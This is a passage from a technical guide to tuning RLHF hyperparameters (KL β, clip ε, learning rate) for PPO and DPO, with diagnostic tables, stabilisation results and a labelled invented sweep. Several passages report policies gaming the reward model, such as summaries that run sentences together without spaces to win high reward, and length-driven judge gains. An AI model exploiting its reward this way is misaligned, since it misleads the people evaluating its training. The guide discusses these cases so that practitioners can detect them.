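The β values don't rank the rows from weakest to strongest KL penalty, because reward scale and response length differ between rows. The repeated ε value of 0.2 looks more like an inherited default than the result of separate tuning. In the current recipe, ε has no effect because the policy makes only one update on each batch.

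### A tuning procedure

Some errors make tuning pointless and are worth ruling out first. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same network gives the same token a different probability each time, which makes the KL estimate unreliable and moves the ratios away from 1 before any update. They also use separate tokens for padding and for the end of a text. If a program uses one token for both and ignores padding during fine-tuning, the model never learns to stop.

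The reward model also needs checking against the judge that will evaluate the policy. Huang and colleagues compared their reward models with GPT-3.5, which later judged the summaries. The 1-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, worse than guessing, while the two larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. If a reward model disagrees with the judge on most pairs, no value of β can produce a policy that the judge rates well.

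After these checks, a team can tune the settings in this order:

1. Fix the reward scale. Score a few thousand responses from the reference model, set their standard deviation to 1, and keep that scale for every run. Fix the maximum response length as well, since the penalty grows with length.
2. Find a stable learning rate. Use a moderate β and a single update per batch, which takes ε out of the picture. Raise the learning rate by a factor of about three between short runs until one becomes unstable, then go back at least one step.
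3. Sweep β on a logarithmic grid, such as 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, because its effect depends on ratios rather than differences. Run at least three random seeds for each value, at close to the full run length.
4. Save checkpoints at similar KL values in every run, and have people or an independent model judge them on held-out prompts. Checkpoints at equal KL show whether one setting makes better use of the same drift. Checkpoints further along show when each run starts to get worse.
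5. Add passes or minibatches only now, and watch the share of clipped tokens. If quality holds, the extra updates save sampling time. If it falls, compare a smaller ε with fewer updates.
6. Repeat a small part of the β sweep with the final settings, because the extra updates will have changed how far the policy drifts.

### A sweep in which the highest reward misleads

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a policy on rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model. The team tries four values of β, with three seeds each. A judge compares each trained policy's responses with the supervised model's on 500 held-out prompts. A length-corrected win rate of 50% means no improvement.

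| β | Final score | Final KL, in nats | Score minus penalty | Final win rate, by seed | Average win rate at 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.50 | 57%, 58%, 59% | Not reached |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 8 | 1.30 | 65%, 66%, 67% | 66% |
| 0.03 | 2.8 | 22 | 2.14 | 56%, 64%, 66% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 60 | 2.90 | 29%, 44%, 50% | 60% |

The run at β = 0.01 has the highest score, even after subtracting the KL penalty, but its responses are the worst in the table. They win only 41% of comparisons, so the team would have done better to keep the supervised model. Subtracting the penalty doesn't help in choosing β, because a smaller β also makes the penalty smaller.

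At 8 nats, the policies trained at 0.1 and 0.03 are practically equal, given that a win rate near 66% over 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2 points for each seed. Most of the difference at the end must therefore come from the runs at 0.03 drifting further after that point. The policies at 0.01 were already worse at 8 nats, so stopping early would not have made them as good. They may have passed that point too quickly for the advantage estimates to stay accurate.

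With only one run per setting, a team could have seen 66% at β = 0.03 and 65% at 0.1, and would have picked 0.03, the setting with the one poor seed. With all twelve runs, 0.1 is the safer choice. The team could then try 0.17 and 0.06, or train at 0.03 and stop at about 8 nats.

Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained each model size with four seeds. Two of the 1-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. They earned a higher reward than the others even after the KL penalty, which at a β of 0.05 subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points. Judged by GPT-3.5, their summaries beat human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run sentences together without spaces. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 85 nats meant an average of at least 1.6 nats per token, a warning sign that was visible in the logs.

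Held-out judgement has weaknesses too. In the same experiments, the PPO policies' win rates rose with summary length, either because longer summaries were better or because the judge favoured length. The PPO policies still beat the supervised ones when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, but without that check, part of the gain would have been doubtful.

A single test can also miss damage. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer with or without reasoning. After the RLHF stage, the model gained 20.1 points on ArenaHard, in which a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts, but lost 20.7 points on IFEval, the test of exact format instructions. They attribute the loss partly to a conflict between the reward model's preferences and strict constraints. A later stage of training with automatic checks raised the IFEval score by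 more than it had fallen.

### Reading the training logs

Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring KL, perplexity and response length, which they consider more informative than the reward or the training loss. They note that these measurements reveal serious deviations promptly but are not a reliable way to choose the better of two similar policies.

Critic error needs rescaling before it means anything, because doubling the rewards quadruples the squared error. A common alternative is explained variance:

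$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

where R is the reward that a response went on to earn and V the critic's prediction. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant guess. Sampled diversity also needs regular measurement, on a fixed set of prompts.

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause. The tests below work best on copies of the run started from the same checkpoint, with one change in each copy.

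| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, KL and length all rise | Better, fuller answers; or padding that the reward model overrates | Judge old and new responses of similar length. Score both with a second reward model trained on other data |
| Reward is flat and KL stays low | β too high; or learning rate too low | Cut β to a tenth in one copy and triple the learning rate in another. See which one moves |
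| Reward drops and KL jumps | Too many updates per batch; an outdated critic; or a fault in the reward program | Make one update per batch in one copy. In another, train only the critic for a while. Score old responses again and compare |
| The critic's explained variance falls | A policy that changes too fast; or rewards that have become hard to predict | Freeze the policy and keep training the critic. If its predictions recover, the policy was moving too fast |
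| Many tokens are outside the clip band before the first update | Dropout; or different probabilities in the generation and training programs | Switch off dropout. Then compare both programs' probabilities for the same text and weights |
| The share of clipped tokens climbs during each batch | Learning rate too high; or too many passes | Halve each one in a separate copy and compare judged quality at equal KL |
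| Entropy and sampled diversity both fall | Fewer wrong answers; or mode collapse | Measure diversity among correct or highly rated responses only |
| Entropy is steady but sampled diversity is low | A reference model that was already narrow; or varied wording of the same ideas | Measure the reference model in the same way, using embedding distance as well as n-grams |
| Average KL is clearly negative under k1 | Sampling at a different temperature from the one used to calculate probabilities; or mishandled padding | Sample from the unmodified distribution and leave out padding |
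| Changing β makes no difference | A penalty with the wrong gradient; or rewards that are far larger than the penalty | Set every reward to 0 and start from a policy that has drifted. KL should fall |

The last test guards against mistakes that normal logs don't show. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes an error in the GRPO code of TRL, the training library. A line in the KL correction replaced each token's importance ratio with an average over the whole response. The loss kept falling and the policy appeared to improve, although the gradients were wrong throughout. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3. Bajaj concludes that no measurement taken during training could have exposed it. A small test outside training could have, for example by checking the gradient of a three-token policy against one worked out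 by hand.

### Stabilising measures that researchers have tested

#### PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues built PPO-max from the parts that had kept their separate experiments stable:

- They normalise rewards with a running mean and standard deviation and clip extreme values.
- They subtract a KL penalty with β = 0.05.
- They start the critic from the reward model and train it before the policy, and they clip its loss.
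- They limit the size of the gradient and keep only a small stock of past responses.
- They mix ordinary pretraining text into the updates.

Adding more stabilizing measures did not always make training more stable. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation made little difference by itself. Changes to the advantages and to the critic's loss interfered with each other, so the researchers advise against combining every kind of rescaling. They prefer to clip the rewards loosely and rely mainly on the KL penalty to restrain the policy.

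On English prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max policy 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. Scores on C-Eval, a Chinese test of knowledge and reasoning, dropped after PPO, and the pretraining text made the drop smaller. These comparisons are with the supervised model, not plain PPO, so they don't show how much each part of the recipe contributed. Zheng and colleagues also say they aimed more for stability than for the best final performance.

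#### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective, which discourages the policy from becoming too certain. Unlike a KL penalty, it needs no reference model, but it rewards uncertainty over any tokens, sensible or not. Entropy is highest when the policy picks every token uniformly at random, which gives 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 to a PPO setup that normally converged. They capped the bonus because the optimiser tends to push it as high as it can. The run was stable with the right cap, but changing the cap by only 10% made training fail. Even when the bonus worked, it had no clear advantage over a KL penalty, and they recommend the penalty instead.

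Their result applies to a fixed entropy bonus in dialogue training with a learned reward model. It doesn't rule out other ways of preserving entropy, such as DAPO's higher upper clip threshold.

#### Measures held in reserve

Wang, Lee and colleagues keep their normal recipe simple and add three measures only when an RLHF run shows signs of early collapse. The first is a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

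The second changes how the loss combines tokens. A token-level loss averages over all tokens in the batch, so a response of 900 tokens has nine times the weight of one with 100. A sequence-level loss first averages within each response, so both get the same weight. In their runs, switching to the sequence-level loss curbed sharp increases in length. DAPO switched from a sequence-level to a token-level loss for long mathematical reasoning, where an automatic check supplied the reward.

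The third is reward shaping, which normalises the scores within each group and then applies the hyperbolic tangent, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose eight responses score 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 17, and the 17 is an error. Normalising turns the 17 into 2.62, and the hyperbolic tangent reduces that to 0.99. The faulty response's lead over the next-best responses was 7.5 times the gap between the responses that scored 2 and those that scored 0, and it is now about 3.6 times that gap. The faulty response still has the highest score, but it has less influence on the update.

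The table shows the best checkpoint from each configuration before any collapse. Style control corrects the ArenaHard score for features such as length.

| Reward model | Measures | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
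| 72 billion | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| 72 billion | None of the three | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

With the small reward model, the second and third measures extended the useful part of the run from 350 steps to 950. Reward shaping raised the ordinary score but slightly lowered the style-controlled score, so some of the later gain probably came from style. With the large reward model, the run without any of the measures did at least as well as the runs with them. The policies also differed between the two groups of rows, so the jump from about 50 to 90 does not measure the effect of the reward model.

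The evidence for the KL penalty is weaker than for the other two measures. Wang, Lee and colleagues say that adding it helps when a run collapses early, but every run in the table with the small reward model includes it, so there is no comparable run without it.

They also try to prevent instability by choosing prompts carefully. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often led to unstable runs or collapse, so they train the policy on a subset of the prompts from that data. They leave out mathematics and competitive programming, for which later stages have automatic checks. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered the score on the 2025 AIME competition by 2%.

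Together, these tests support improving the reward before adding restraints. If the reward model is modest, a KL penalty is the best-supported fallback. An entropy bonus is harder to justify because it needs precise tuning.

### What tuning costs, and whether DPO avoids it

The sweep in the invented example needs twelve runs. If each were as long as the InstructGPT run, together they would generate about three million responses, not counting the search for a learning rate or the tests of batch reuse. Judging five checkpoints from each run on 500 prompts would take 30,000 comparisons, not far below the 39,000 pairs that annotators labelled for Zheng and colleagues' Chinese reward model.

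Each run is also expensive. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100 GPUs, and for their largest policy they still had to move the reference and reward models into CPU memory. Zheng and colleagues say that the cost of trial and error keeps many researchers from attempting RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a learning rate at each training stage, but Huang and colleagues reduced the trial and error by using one rate for all three stages and every model size. Huang and colleagues' larger policies did well, so a full sweep is not always necessary, but the two failed seeds show the risk of checking only one run.

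A team can reduce human evaluation by having a language model judge most checkpoints, so that people compare only the last two or three settings. The team can also save compute by tuning with a smaller policy and the full-size reward model, since Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the KL at which quality peaked. However, Bai and colleagues found small policies harder to stabilise, so the final choice still needs at least one check at full size.

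DPO removes much of this work, since it has no separate reward model, critic or clip threshold and needs no sampling during training. Huang and colleagues' DPO runs went once through about 93,000 pairs, while each PPO run generated a million summaries. But DPO keeps the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and a β of its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

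where y_w is again the preferred response. To predict an 88% preference, the expression inside σ has to equal 2. At β = 0.5 the policy can achieve this by moving the two log-probabilities 4 nats apart, relative to the reference model. At β = 0.05 it needs 40 nats. A small β therefore asks for much larger changes to fit the same comparisons.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses' implied rewards. In Huang and colleagues' runs, both rewards generally fell, which means that even the preferred summaries were becoming less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the comparison data contains no information about their quality. As described earlier, policies trained with DPO can also get worse as they drift.

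In the same experiments, with β set to 0.05 to match PPO, DPO's implied reward predicted held-out preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. Huang and colleagues suggest that the β in the loss may be one cause. They tried only one β, so a better value might have narrowed the gap. Another cause may be that DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to represent a preference that a reward model can represent with a single number.

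DPO avoids the failures that come from a critic or from reusing batches, and sweeping its β takes much less compute than a PPO sweep. It still requires several seeds and held-out comparisons, and judging a checkpoint takes the same effort whichever method produced it.
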